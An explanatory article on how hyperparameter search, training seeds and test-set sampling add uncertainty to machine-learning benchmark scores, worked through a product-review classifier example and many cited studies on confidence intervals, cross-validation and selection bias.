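# Hyperparameter selection as a source of uncertainty in machine-learning evaluation

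## How a benchmark score is produced

In machine learning, a benchmark is a task with a fixed set of examples and a rule for scoring answers, used to compare models. The score in a paper, such as an accuracy of 85.0%, belongs to one trained model or a handful of them. Before training a model, researchers have to choose its hyperparameters (sometimes called metaparameters or meta-parameters), which are settings that stay fixed during training and are not learned from the data. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. Researchers usually try a number of settings and keep whichever does best. An equally reasonable search might have led to different settings, a different model and a different score. Hyperparameter selection is therefore a source of uncertainty in evaluation, alongside more familiar ones such as the limited number of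 test examples.

### One small study

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 product reviews, each labelled favourable or unfavourable, and wants a classifier that predicts the label from the text. The numbers in this example are invented, but the steps are standard.

The researcher shuffles the reviews and splits them into a training set of 6,000, a development set of 2,000 (often called the validation set) and a test set of 2,000. Training fits the model's weights to the training set. The researcher then uses the development set to choose among trained models and leaves the test set untouched until the end. The model is not scored on its own training data because a model that had merely memorised its examples would score very well. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, says the researcher should use the test set only once, since repeated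 use biases the estimate.

The sizes of the training and test sets are a convention. For a simple two-way split, Raschka gives two thirds for training and one third for testing as typical, with 60/40, 70/30, 80/20 and even 90/10 also common. Bischl, Binder and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hyperparameter Optimization* that a large training set leaves a small test set, which makes the score noisy, while a small training set produces a model somewhat worse than one trained on the full data.

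The shuffle is random, and in small datasets it can matter a good deal. Raschka illustrates this with the Iris dataset, which has 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. One random split puts 38, 28 and 34 flowers from the three species in the training set and leaves 12, 22 and 16 for the test set, so the least common species in training is the most common in testing. Splitting each species separately (stratification) prevents this imbalance, but chance still determines which individual flowers end up in each set.

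Next the researcher needs a search space. A configuration assigns a value to every hyperparameter, and the search space is the set or distribution of configurations that the search can try. This study tunes three hyperparameters: the learning rate, between 0.00001 and 0.001; the batch size, meaning the number of reviews used for each weight update, at 16, 32 or 64; and the dropout rate, the fraction of the network's units that training switches off at random at each step, between 0 and 0.5. These bounds come from habit, earlier papers and the graphics card's memory, not from the data, and an equally careful colleague could have stopped the learning rate at 0.0003. The researcher also has to choose a scale for sampling. Criteo AI Lab's *Hyper-parameter optimization algorithms* recommends drawing learning rates on a logarithmic scale, which here makes a value below 0.0001 as likely as one above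 it.

The search tries configurations and keeps the one with the best development score. Many researchers do this by hand. Among the automatic methods, grid search fixes a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. Five values for each of three hyperparameters make 125 configurations, and a fourth hyperparameter raises that to 625. Random search draws configurations independently from the search space, and the researcher can stop after any number, such as 20. Bayesian search might draw the first 5 of 20 configurations at random and then use the results to pick the other 15. The lecture from Paris Saclay (2025) describes this as a loop of suggesting hyperparameters, evaluating them, and updating a surrogate (a statistical model that predicts the score of untried configurations with little compute).

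The review study uses random search with 20 trials. Each trial trains one configuration on the training set and scores it on the development set. Twenty trials is a modest but realistic number. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for geospatial AI, allows at most 16 per dataset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which deals with algorithms for control tasks, recommends 25 to 50 as a practical compromise and considers 200 infeasible for many evaluations. Still, 20 trials sample the search space thinly. The probability that all of them miss the best 5% of the space is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. Another 20 trials would have given the researcher different configurations to choose from.

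Chance also affects each trial. Training starts from random initial weights and goes through the reviews in a random order. The seed, a number the researcher passes to the program, determines both. With a different seed, the same configuration produces a slightly different model, and its accuracy might differ by half a point.

Suppose the eleventh configuration wins, with 86.1% on the development set against 85.9% for the runner-up, a gap of four reviews out of 2,000. A different seed, or a different 2,000 development reviews, could easily have reversed the order. The 86.1% is probably also too high, because the configuration won partly by luck on those particular reviews, so the researcher now uses the test set. The winner labels 1,700 of the 2,000 test reviews correctly, and the paper reports "85.0% plus or minus 1.6".

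### Where the 1.6 comes from

Give each test review a 1 if the model got it right and a 0 if it did not. The mean is 0.85. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.357. Both describe the spread of individual results. The standard error describes something else, namely how far the mean itself would typically wander from one draw of 2,000 reviews to the next:

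$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times 0.15}{2000}}\approx 0.0080, \qquad 1.96\times \mathrm{SE}\approx 0.016.$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 83.4% to 86.6%. If many researchers each drew a new test set and calculated an interval this way for the same model, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the whole population of reviews that the test reviews came from.

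This simple formula (the Wald interval) is unreliable near 0% and 100%, so Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, prefers the Wilson interval, a corrected version for proportions. For 19 right answers out of 20, the simple formula gives an impossible upper limit of 104.6%, while the Wilson interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. For 1,700 out of 2,000, the two intervals agree to within 0.1 percentage points.

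For scores more complicated than accuracy, there may be no convenient formula for the interval, so researchers often use the bootstrap. A program draws 2,000 reviews from the test set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *PaperCritic* (2026) reports that a model that reviews scientific papers scored 45.14% in a single run on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The test set had only 100 papers, and 100,000 resamples gave a wide interval, from 39.20% to 50.81%.

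Researchers with little data often prefer cross-validation to a single split. Ten-fold cross-validation would divide the 10,000 reviews into ten folds of 1,000 and produce ten models, training each on nine folds and scoring it on the tenth. Researchers can then use the spread of the ten scores to calculate a "plus or minus". But any two models share 8,000 of their 9,000 training reviews, so the scores are not independent, and as Bischl and colleagues point out, the variance of their average does not fall in proportion to the number of splits.

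Another option is to keep the data and the winning configuration and train again. *GEO-Bench-2* requires users to repeat training with the best configuration five times after the search and evaluate on the test set, to account for randomness in training. Suppose that five seeds give the review classifier 84.2, 84.9, 85.0, 85.3 and 85.6. The mean is again 85.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standard error (the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{5}$) of 0.2. The researcher could now honestly report 85.0 ± 1.6, 85.0 ± 0.5 or 85.0 ± 0.2.

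Ortin distinguishes the standard deviation from the confidence interval. The standard deviation measures stability, or how much the system's results vary from run to run. A confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, measures how precisely the experiment has estimated the average. Running fifty more seeds would shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged.

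### What researchers report

In *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors at two leading conferences how they ran their experiments. Varoquaux reports response rates of 35.6% for NeurIPS and 48.6% for ICLR, so the answers come from a self-selected minority. The vast majority of respondents with empirical papers tuned hyperparameters. Almost half of those did it by hand, and most of the automatic tuning was grid search. A typical search covered three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 model fits. Respondents typically reported four results per model and task to measure variance, and around half used a different seed for each experiment.

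Recent surveys show that how often papers report uncertainty varies widely across machine learning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16.0%. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 101 papers from 2019 to 2023. Of the 83 that had repeated results to summarise, only 32 gave any measure of their spread. Reporting is much more common in graph learning, where *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) extracted results from 885 papers and found that the share reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% since 2022.

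Some of the gap between 16% and 80% comes from different definitions. Ritzert counts a paper if more than 30% of its results include a standard deviation, while Bean and colleagues looked for uncertainty estimates or tests used in comparing results. Cost must also explain some of the gap. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports the loss from a single run without error bars and describes this as common practice in its area, because repeating full training runs with new seeds is often prohibitively expensive. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) describes a widespread practice in medical imaging of putting the highest mean in bold without showing its uncertainty, for which cost is a weaker excuse.

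All these counts measure whether a paper reports a spread, regardless of its source. Conferences have begun to ask authors to specify the source. In 2021, the NeurIPS author checklist had a single line on statistics, which asked for error bars and gave the random seed as an example (Recht, 2025). The checklist wording given in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) is much more demanding. It says authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Its examples of such factors are the train/test split, initialization, the random drawing of some parameter, and an overall run with given experimental conditions. It does not explicitly mention a fresh hyperparameter search.

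A few recent papers label their intervals carefully. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, reports one interval for the choice of tasks and another for variation between runs on the same tasks. It also reports paired tests for differences between models, because these statistics are used for different questions. In *Selecting Hyperparameters for Tree-Boosting* (2026), which compares search methods for models built from many small decision trees, the confidence intervals represent the randomness of hyperparameter selection. This is a somewhat special case, since the paper studies the search itself.

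The 1.6 in the review study came from 2,000 test reviews and one finished model. The shuffle, the 20 draws, and the training run that put the eleventh configuration four reviews ahead each happened once. The formula has no term for any of them, or for the bounds of the search space. Whether it needs such terms depends on the target quantity, the number the researcher wants the score to estimate. That could be the accuracy of this particular classifier, or the average accuracy that the whole pipeline, from raw data through the search to the final model, would deliver if somebody else ran it. A reader who sees "85.0% plus or minus 1.6" cannot tell which the researcher meant.

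## What an interval over test examples or folds measures

The 85.0% in the review study could estimate any of three quantities. The interval of plus or minus 1.6 is correct for one and too narrow for the other two.

### Three target quantities

*Model accuracy* is the true accuracy of this one finished classifier, which is fixed because the weights no longer change. *Configuration accuracy* is the average model accuracy over many training runs that use the winning learning rate, batch size and dropout rate but different seeds. *Pipeline accuracy* is the average model accuracy over repetitions of the whole procedure, each of which draws 20 new configurations, selects a winner and trains a new final model.

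A business about to deploy the classifier needs to know model accuracy. Someone planning to copy the published settings and retrain needs configuration accuracy. A researcher who says that method A beats method B usually means pipeline accuracy, because other people will tune both methods again on their own data.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish the performance of a fitted model from that of the algorithm that produced it. They note that papers often confuse the two. A paper might claim that logistic regression performs well on some problem, which is a statement about the algorithm, but support the claim with a test of one fitted model. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* counts hyperparameter search, early stopping and checkpoint selection as parts of the algorithm, as long as they use only the training data. In the review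 study, the training data in this sense include both the 6,000 training reviews and the 2,000 development reviews.

Both papers also average over fresh samples of training data. The calculation below keeps the 8,000 training reviews fixed, which isolates the effect of the search.

### The law of total variance

Write $S$ for the test score, $M$ for the trained model, $A(M)$ for its model accuracy and $C$ for the configuration that the search picked. The law of total variance says that the variance of a random quantity equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between the group averages. Grouping scores by model, and then models by configuration, gives

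$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid M)]}_{\text{test items}}+\underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(A(M)\mid C)]}_{\text{seeds}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(E[A(M)\mid C])}_{\text{search}}.$$

The item term is the spread of scores that one model would get on different test sets. The seed term is the spread of scores among models trained from the same configuration. The search term is the spread of scores among the configurations that different searches would pick, with each configuration's score averaged over seeds. The usual formula estimates only the item term. This is enough for model accuracy, because the model is fixed and the other two terms are therefore zero.

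The review study's standard error of 0.80 percentage points gives an item variance of 0.64. Suppose, using invented figures, that the standard deviation is 0.5 points between seeds and 0.7 points between repeated searches. Variances add, so the standard deviations have to be squared first.

| Target quantity | What changes between repetitions | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | Test reviews | 0.64 | ±1.56 |
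| Configuration accuracy | Test reviews, seed | 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89 | ±1.85 |
| Pipeline accuracy | Test reviews, seed, search | 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.49 = 1.38 | ±2.30 |

If the errors are roughly normal, an interval of ±1.56 contains the pipeline accuracy about 82% of the time, not 95%.

Even with more test data, the printed interval would be too narrow. With 200,000 test reviews it shrinks to ±0.16, but the correct interval for pipeline accuracy is still ±1.69. With the original test set, retraining the winning configuration with five seeds and averaging narrows the correct interval only slightly, from ±2.30 to about ±2.13, because all five models use the same configuration from the same search.

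An interval for model accuracy is acceptable as long as the source of variation it measures is correctly stated. *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) trained each of its main models once, with seed 42, and computed intervals by resampling 900 test items. It describes them as reflecting variation in test items, not in training runs.

The seed term can also rise as the training set grows. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) applies the same law to single-seed scores in Bayesian deep learning, where models output probabilities and not just point predictions. According to the paper, the variance can spike at particular training sizes instead of falling steadily, which makes a score from one run less reliable even though the model had more data.

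### What one run cannot tell

A researcher who ran the search once and trained one final model cannot calculate the 0.5 or the 0.7 from the test results, because all 2,000 right and wrong answers come from the same model. Estimating either number takes more runs.

If pipeline accuracy is also averaged over fresh training data, more computing power is not enough to estimate it. Luo and Barber consider tests that treat the algorithm as a black box, running it any number of times without analysing how it works. They prove that no such test can reveal much about average performance on training sets of size $n$ unless the available dataset is many times larger than $n$. The review pipeline uses 8,000 reviews for training and selection, and the researcher has 10,000 in total, which is not enough for even two independent runs. Luo and Barber also show that assuming the algorithm is stable, so that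 small changes in the data hardly alter the model, doesn't help until the algorithm is so stable that its fitted models are practically identical.

This limit applies only to guarantees that hold for every algorithm and every data distribution. Researchers can still estimate the seed and search terms on a fixed dataset. Those estimates are useful, but they leave out any difference that another 8,000 reviews would have made.

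Even if a pipeline's average accuracy is known exactly, a single run may score above or below it. Lehmann and Paromau (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, therefore recommend reporting quantiles of the scores from repeated runs, such as the accuracy that nine runs in ten exceed. For a hospital or a bank, a bad run may matter more than the average one. Lehmann and Paromau vary the data split, the initial weights or the seed of the hyperparameter search, one at a time, and find that 10 to 25 runs are enough for useful intervals.

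### Comparing two methods

Suppose a second method also went through its own search, and the researcher tests both final classifiers on the same 2,000 reviews. Some reviews are hard for any classifier, for instance because they are sarcastic. If the test set contains many of these, both scores fall, but the difference between them barely changes. The researcher can use this by calculating the difference review by review (a paired comparison).

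Reviews that both classifiers get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. If exactly one classifier is right on 5% of the reviews and the overall gap is small, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{0.05/2000}$, or 0.5 points, and the paired 95% interval is ±0.98 points. With two separate test sets, the standard error would have been 1.13 points.

Tuning noise does not cancel in this way. Each method had its own search and its own seed, and a lucky search for one does nothing for the other. Both methods' variances therefore enter the sum. With the same invented standard deviations as before,

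$$\mathrm{SE}_\Delta=\sqrt{0.5^2+2\,(0.7^2+0.5^2)}\approx 1.32,$$

and the interval becomes ±2.58. For a single score, leaving out tuning and seeds made the interval about a third too narrow. For the difference, the correct interval is more than two and a half times as wide as the printed one. If the two pipelines were in truth equally good, a paired test over the reviews would declare a significant difference in about 46% of such comparisons, not in 5%.

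*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the total variance in language model evaluations into data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, which arises because a model can give different answers to the same question. In paired comparisons across many models, the prediction variance is typically larger than the data variance.

*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, handles seeds in a way that others could copy. Its authors trained each detector with three seeds and estimated the item variance $V_{\text{boot}}$ by resampling the people and recording sessions in the test data. For one training condition, and for the difference between conditions A and B, they use

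$$\mathrm{SE}^2=V_{\text{boot}}+\frac{s^2}{3},\qquad \mathrm{SE}_\Delta^2=V_{\text{boot},\Delta}+\frac{s_A^2}{3}+\frac{s_B^2}{3},$$

where $s^2$ is the sample variance across seeds. The resampling is paired and the seed variances are not, as in the review example. Three seeds give only a rough idea of $s^2$, so for a single condition the authors replace the multiplier 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is 4.30. The formula has no search term. It would acquire one if each of the three runs repeated the search from scratch, because $s^2$ would then be the variance between complete runs.

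### Why folds need a correction

Ten-fold cross-validation produces ten scores, and the obvious standard error for their mean is their standard deviation $s$ divided by $\sqrt{10}$. If $s$ is 1.2 points, the standard error is 0.38 points, and the 95% interval, using a t multiplier of 2.26, is ±0.86 points. This calculation treats the scores as independent, but the models have overlapping training data, and each fold used to test one model is also used to train the other nine. The interval is therefore too narrow even if the researcher didn't tune any hyperparameters.

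Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived the best-known correction. Take $J$ random splits of the data, each with $n_1$ training and $n_2$ test examples, and suppose that every split score has variance $\sigma^2$ and that any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right),$$

whereas the sample variance $s^2$ is on average only $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A positive correlation thus does damage twice, since the average varies more than it would with independent scores, and the scores look more alike than they should. Dividing one expression by the other shows that the researcher should multiply $s^2$ by $1/J+\rho/(1-\rho)$ and not by $1/J$.

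The correlation is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio substitute $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, which would be exact if a model's error on an example depended on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples were in it. This gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})\approx\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s^2.$$

For ten folds, 1/10 becomes 1/10 + 1/9, or 0.211. The standard error grows by a factor of 1.45, and ±0.86 becomes ±1.25.

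Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on a letter-recognition dataset, drawing 500 samples of 300 examples each from its 20,000. They set their tests to reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected far more often, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%.

The correction is still something of a rule of thumb for ten folds, because it was derived for random splits, whose test sets overlap. The test sets in ten-fold cross-validation do not overlap, so under the assumption about errors above, their scores would be uncorrelated. The scores are still correlated through the training data, which the assumption ignores.

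Evidence also suggests that the substitute for $\rho$ can be too pessimistic for random splits. With 20% of the data in each test set, it implies that 20 splits reduce the variance roughly fourfold relative to one, and that the first five provide most of that reduction. On real data, *Crossing the Validation Crisis* found that 20 splits could reduce the noise from finite test data as much as a test set about 11 times larger would. That figure excludes differences between the trained models, so it does not directly test the whole formula.

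### No exact answer from one cross-validation

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula gives the correct variance of a K-fold cross-validation estimate, on average, for every data distribution.

The proof is short. Cross-validation on $n$ examples, with $m$ in each fold, yields $n$ individual errors. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one error, $\omega$ the covariance between two errors in the same fold (which come from the same model), and $\gamma$ the covariance between two errors in different folds. The variance of the average error is

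$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2+\frac{m-1}{n}\omega+\frac{n-m}{n}\gamma.$$

An unbiased estimator has to be a weighted sum of squared errors and products of two errors. If the mean error is $\mu$, the expected value is $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ for a square, $\omega + \mu^2$ for a product of two errors from the same fold, and $\gamma + \mu^2$ for a product of errors from different folds. The $\mu^2$ terms cancel only if the weights add up to zero. But to reproduce the formula, the weights must total $1/n$ for the squares, $(m-1)/n$ for pairs within a fold and $(n-m)/n$ for pairs across folds. These totals add up to one, so no set of weights can meet both conditions.

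The theorem still applies when the data are reshuffled and the ten folds repeated, because every repetition uses the same examples. In Bengio and Grandvalet's simulated regression with outliers, the covariance $\gamma$ contributed about as much to the variance as $\sigma^2$ did, even with up to 20 examples per parameter. It contributed little when there were no outliers and plenty of data.

A second difficulty with cross-validation is determining what the average score estimates. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error over many other training sets of the same size better than it estimates the error of the model fitted to all the data. Most users would probably say it estimates the latter. In the standard linear model with normal noise, the residuals (the differences between the data and the fitted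 line) are independent of the fitted coefficients once the input features are given. The cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, and the fitted model's true error depends only on the coefficients, so the score has no information about whether this particular fit is better or worse than average. A score from another dataset with the same features and newly drawn outcomes would be just as good a guide to the model at hand.

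The distinction matters little when a model has few parameters and a great deal of data, because all fits are nearly the same, but it can matter a lot in small studies. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression. They fixed the penalty in advance, so tuning could not affect the results. Ordinary cross-validation intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times wider. Bates and colleagues propose a form of nested cross-validation that estimates the missing variance from repeated splits within the data.

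Statisticians have proposed many other intervals. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) points out that few theoretical results apply across resampling methods, and compares the intervals by experiment instead. The intervals do not all estimate the same generalization error.

In the review study, if the researcher repeats the search inside each fold, using only that fold's training data, the average score estimates the accuracy of the pipeline when trained on a slightly smaller dataset. If all ten folds use one configuration chosen beforehand on other data, the average score estimates that configuration's average accuracy, and the interval again omits uncertainty from the search.

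### When training noise dominates and when it does not

Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about which source of noise matters most. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. For several weeks they interpreted small differences in accuracy between versions of their training data, and built five more versions to try to improve the score. Then they retrained one model three times with the same data and hyperparameters but different seeds. On a test of 1,000 items it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than every data or training-recipe effect they had been interpreting.

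They describe training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which is ±3.4 points for a test of this size. The exact ratio depends on the measure. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7, and the standard deviation between seeds, 4.4, is two and a half times that. Three runs are very few, and they give a 95% interval for the true standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7. The scores also don't look like ordinary scatter. Two runs agree closely and one collapsed, failing to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, against 10% and 3% for the others. This could be an occasional training failure, which a symmetric "plus or minus" describes badly. Either way, a single run was not enough to rank the recipes. They calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points.

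Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026), in *VANTAGE-Bench*, tested 17 finished models on footage from fixed cameras and other images, without training any themselves. They found that the choice of test items was the main source of uncertainty. The median 95% interval was ±1.00 points for locating an object from a description (3,276 items) and ±7.47 points for checking whether an event took place (163 items). When they ran one model three times with different seeds, the standard deviation was below 0.5 points on all five tasks they tested.

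The two results are compatible because "seed" means something different in each study. In the Greek study, the seed changed the starting values of the newly trained weights and the order of the training data, so each seed produced a different model. In VANTAGE-Bench, the weights were fixed and the seed could affect only how the model generated its answers. It could change almost nothing there, because the researchers used greedy decoding, in which the model chooses the most probable next word at every step. Bhat and colleagues wanted to know how well these particular models perform, so model accuracy is the right target and an interval over items is the right interval. Kirouane and Petrocheilos wanted to know whether one training recipe is better than another, and for that question the item term was the smaller part of the variance.

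Training noise can dominate in image generation too. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examines the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), a measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, where lower is better. At a typical FID of about 15, variation in the training seed gives a single model's score a 95% interval of ±0.38, which is larger than the 0.1 gaps that routinely separate published methods. Randomness in generating the images accounts for less than 5% of the variance when each model's score is averaged over ten sets of images.

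*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (Pant, Newpane and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on Nepali written in Latin letters, with three seeds each, and tested them on 1,000 items. On chrF++, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference answer, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.62 to 0.97 points. The 95% interval for one run was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 0.4 to 0.5. The paper's interval over items, which treats the trained models as fixed, shows that Gemma-2-2B scored lower than both other models. Its interval over seeds, which treats the test items as fixed, cannot separate any of the three on this measure.

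Neither interval in the Nepali study reflects a hyperparameter search, because Pant and colleagues used one untuned set of hyperparameters for all three models. They acknowledge that these settings may suit some models better than others, so Gemma-2-2B's lower score may be due to the model or to the shared settings. In VANTAGE-Bench, the researchers tuned the inference settings, such as the prompt, separately for each model. They say that their intervals cover only the sampling of items, not how much a score would change under a different prompt or decoding configuration.

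Even a very small hyperparameter search can add noticeable variance to a score. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous rip currents in video, uses validation data to choose the confidence threshold above which a model's detection counts. Its main intervals come from resampling 71 test videos with each model's threshold held fixed, so they leave out variation from choosing the threshold. When the researchers retrained their medium-sized detector with three seeds, the score at the chosen threshold averaged 0.467 with a standard deviation of 0.040. They attribute part of that spread to the choice of threshold, in addition to training noise.

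## What choosing the best configuration does to a score

In the review study, the eleventh configuration had the highest development score, 86.1%, and then scored 85.0% on the test set. Picking the highest of 20 development scores introduces bias, because the winning score is too high on average. It also introduces variance, because the choice of winner is partly luck and another search might have ended with a different model and a different test score. An untouched test set removes the bias but does not reduce the variance, although people often group both effects as "overfitting the development set" and assume that the test set takes care of both.

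### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that all 20 configurations have a true accuracy of 85% and that each development score has a standard error of 1 point. Some scores land above 85% and some below, purely by chance, and the search keeps the highest. If the errors are independent and normal, the probability that all $n$ of them fall below $x$ standard errors is $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest error is therefore on average

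$$e_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

standard errors, where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For $n=20$ this comes to 1.87, so the winner looks 1.87 points better than it is.

The standard error depends on the size of the development set. For classifiers that are 85% accurate and make independent errors, the winning score is too high by the following number of points:

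| Trials | 500 development reviews | 2,000 reviews | 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.86 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 1.49 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.18 | 2.59 | 1.29 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of trials. Increasing the trials from 20 to 1,000 raises it by less than 75%. Halving the bias requires four times as many reviews in the development set.

These figures are too pessimistic for most real searches, because the errors are not independent. All 20 trials use the same 2,000 reviews, and an unusually hard set lowers every score together without helping any configuration to win. If each score has standard error $\sigma$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the shared part of the error drops out of the contest and the bias becomes

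$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_n .$$

Suppose that for any two of the classifiers, exactly one is right on 5% of the reviews, as in the earlier paired comparison. The correlation between their scores is then about 0.8, and the bias for 20 trials falls from 1.49 points to 0.66.

Seed variation has the opposite effect if the researcher retrains the winner before testing it, because a lucky seed helped it to win and the new seed will probably be less lucky. With the standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds assumed earlier, the winner of 20 equally good configurations would score 1.14 points too high. The review study's drop of 1.1 points can't confirm this, because one model's scores on two separate sets of 2,000 reviews differ with a standard deviation of 1.13 points even without selection.

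Configurations are rarely all equally good, but the bias never changes sign. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) prove this using Jensen's inequality in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*. When scores measure accuracy, the highest development score in a search is at least as high as the score of the truly best configuration. On average, it is therefore at least as high as that configuration's true accuracy, which is at least as high as the true accuracy of whichever configuration the search picks. The size of the bias depends on the number of configurations, the correlation between them, the sample size and how far the best one is ahead of the rest.

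The bias can be very large when data are scarce. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, imitated studies that predict a patient's disease from gene activity. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two classes and 6,000 features. Every feature was noise, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate. They then tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The winning configuration's cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method with one hyperparameter, and 41.7% for a support vector machine with two. On 20,000 fresh samples, the winners were wrong half the time. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the winner's cross-validated error was more than 20 percentage points too low.

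With 40 samples, the standard error of an error rate near 50% is about 8 points. The average bias of 12.2 points for shrunken centroids is roughly what the formula gives for ten unrelated configurations, so a bias this large doesn't require a very large search.

### The luck in which configuration wins

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, ran an experiment that isolates the variance. They generated artificial two-class data, fixed a training set of 256 examples, and trained a classifier at every point of a fine grid over two hyperparameters. Then they drew 100 development sets of 64 examples each and selected the configuration that scored best on each set.

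The development error at each grid point, averaged over the 100 sets, was close to the true error, so the scores were approximately unbiased before selection. But the selected hyperparameters differed widely from set to set, and the resulting models ranged from severely underfitted (too simple for the pattern in the data) to severely overfitted. With 256 examples in each development set, the selections clustered more tightly around the optimum and the true error rates of the selected models varied much less. The training data never changed, so all of this variation came from the development examples. Many of the differing selections did little harm because they fell within a broad range of settings that perform almost equally well.

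A large bias in the winning score does not imply a large variance in the winner's true accuracy. Suppose a search compares two configurations whose true accuracies differ by $\delta$ points, and their development scores have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The better configuration wins with probability $p=\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$. The winning score is too high by $e^{-\delta^2/4}/\sqrt{\pi}$ points on average, and the winner's true accuracy has a standard deviation of $\delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ points across repeated searches. When $\delta=0$, the bias is at its largest, about 0.56 points, but the standard deviation is zero.

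| True gap (points) | Better one wins | Winning score too high by | Standard deviation of the winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The bias is largest when the two configurations are equally good, but in that case it doesn't matter which one is chosen. The variance is greatest when they differ by about two points, because the worse configuration is still chosen occasionally and choosing it lowers performance substantially. Most of the bias is gone at that gap. A random search adds further variance because a second search would also draw different candidates.

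### What a clean test set removes

The winner was chosen without using the test reviews, so the chance errors that raised its development score do not carry over to its test score. For a given winning model, the test score equals the model accuracy on average. Averaged over searches, seeds and test sets, the test score is therefore an unbiased estimate of pipeline accuracy. A larger test set does not reduce the seed and search terms of its variance.

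Suppose the two configurations have true accuracies of 86% and 84%, seeds have no effect, and every researcher has an unlimited test set. About 92% of researchers will report 86.0% and the other 8% will report 84.0%. Each score is correct for that researcher's model, but none equals the pipeline accuracy of 85.8%, even though every researcher followed the usual rules about test data. A larger development set would reduce this variance by making researchers more likely to choose the better configuration. Averaging over repeated searches would also reduce it.

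Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured both effects in the same experiment. They tested eight architectures on five datasets, two of images or image-like signals and three of text, and ran the whole pipeline 30 times for each of the 40 combinations. Every run used a new data split, 30 new random configurations and new seeds. From the 30 models trained in each run, they picked one winner by development score and one by test score. The difference between the two winners' test scores is how much tuning on the test set inflates the score.

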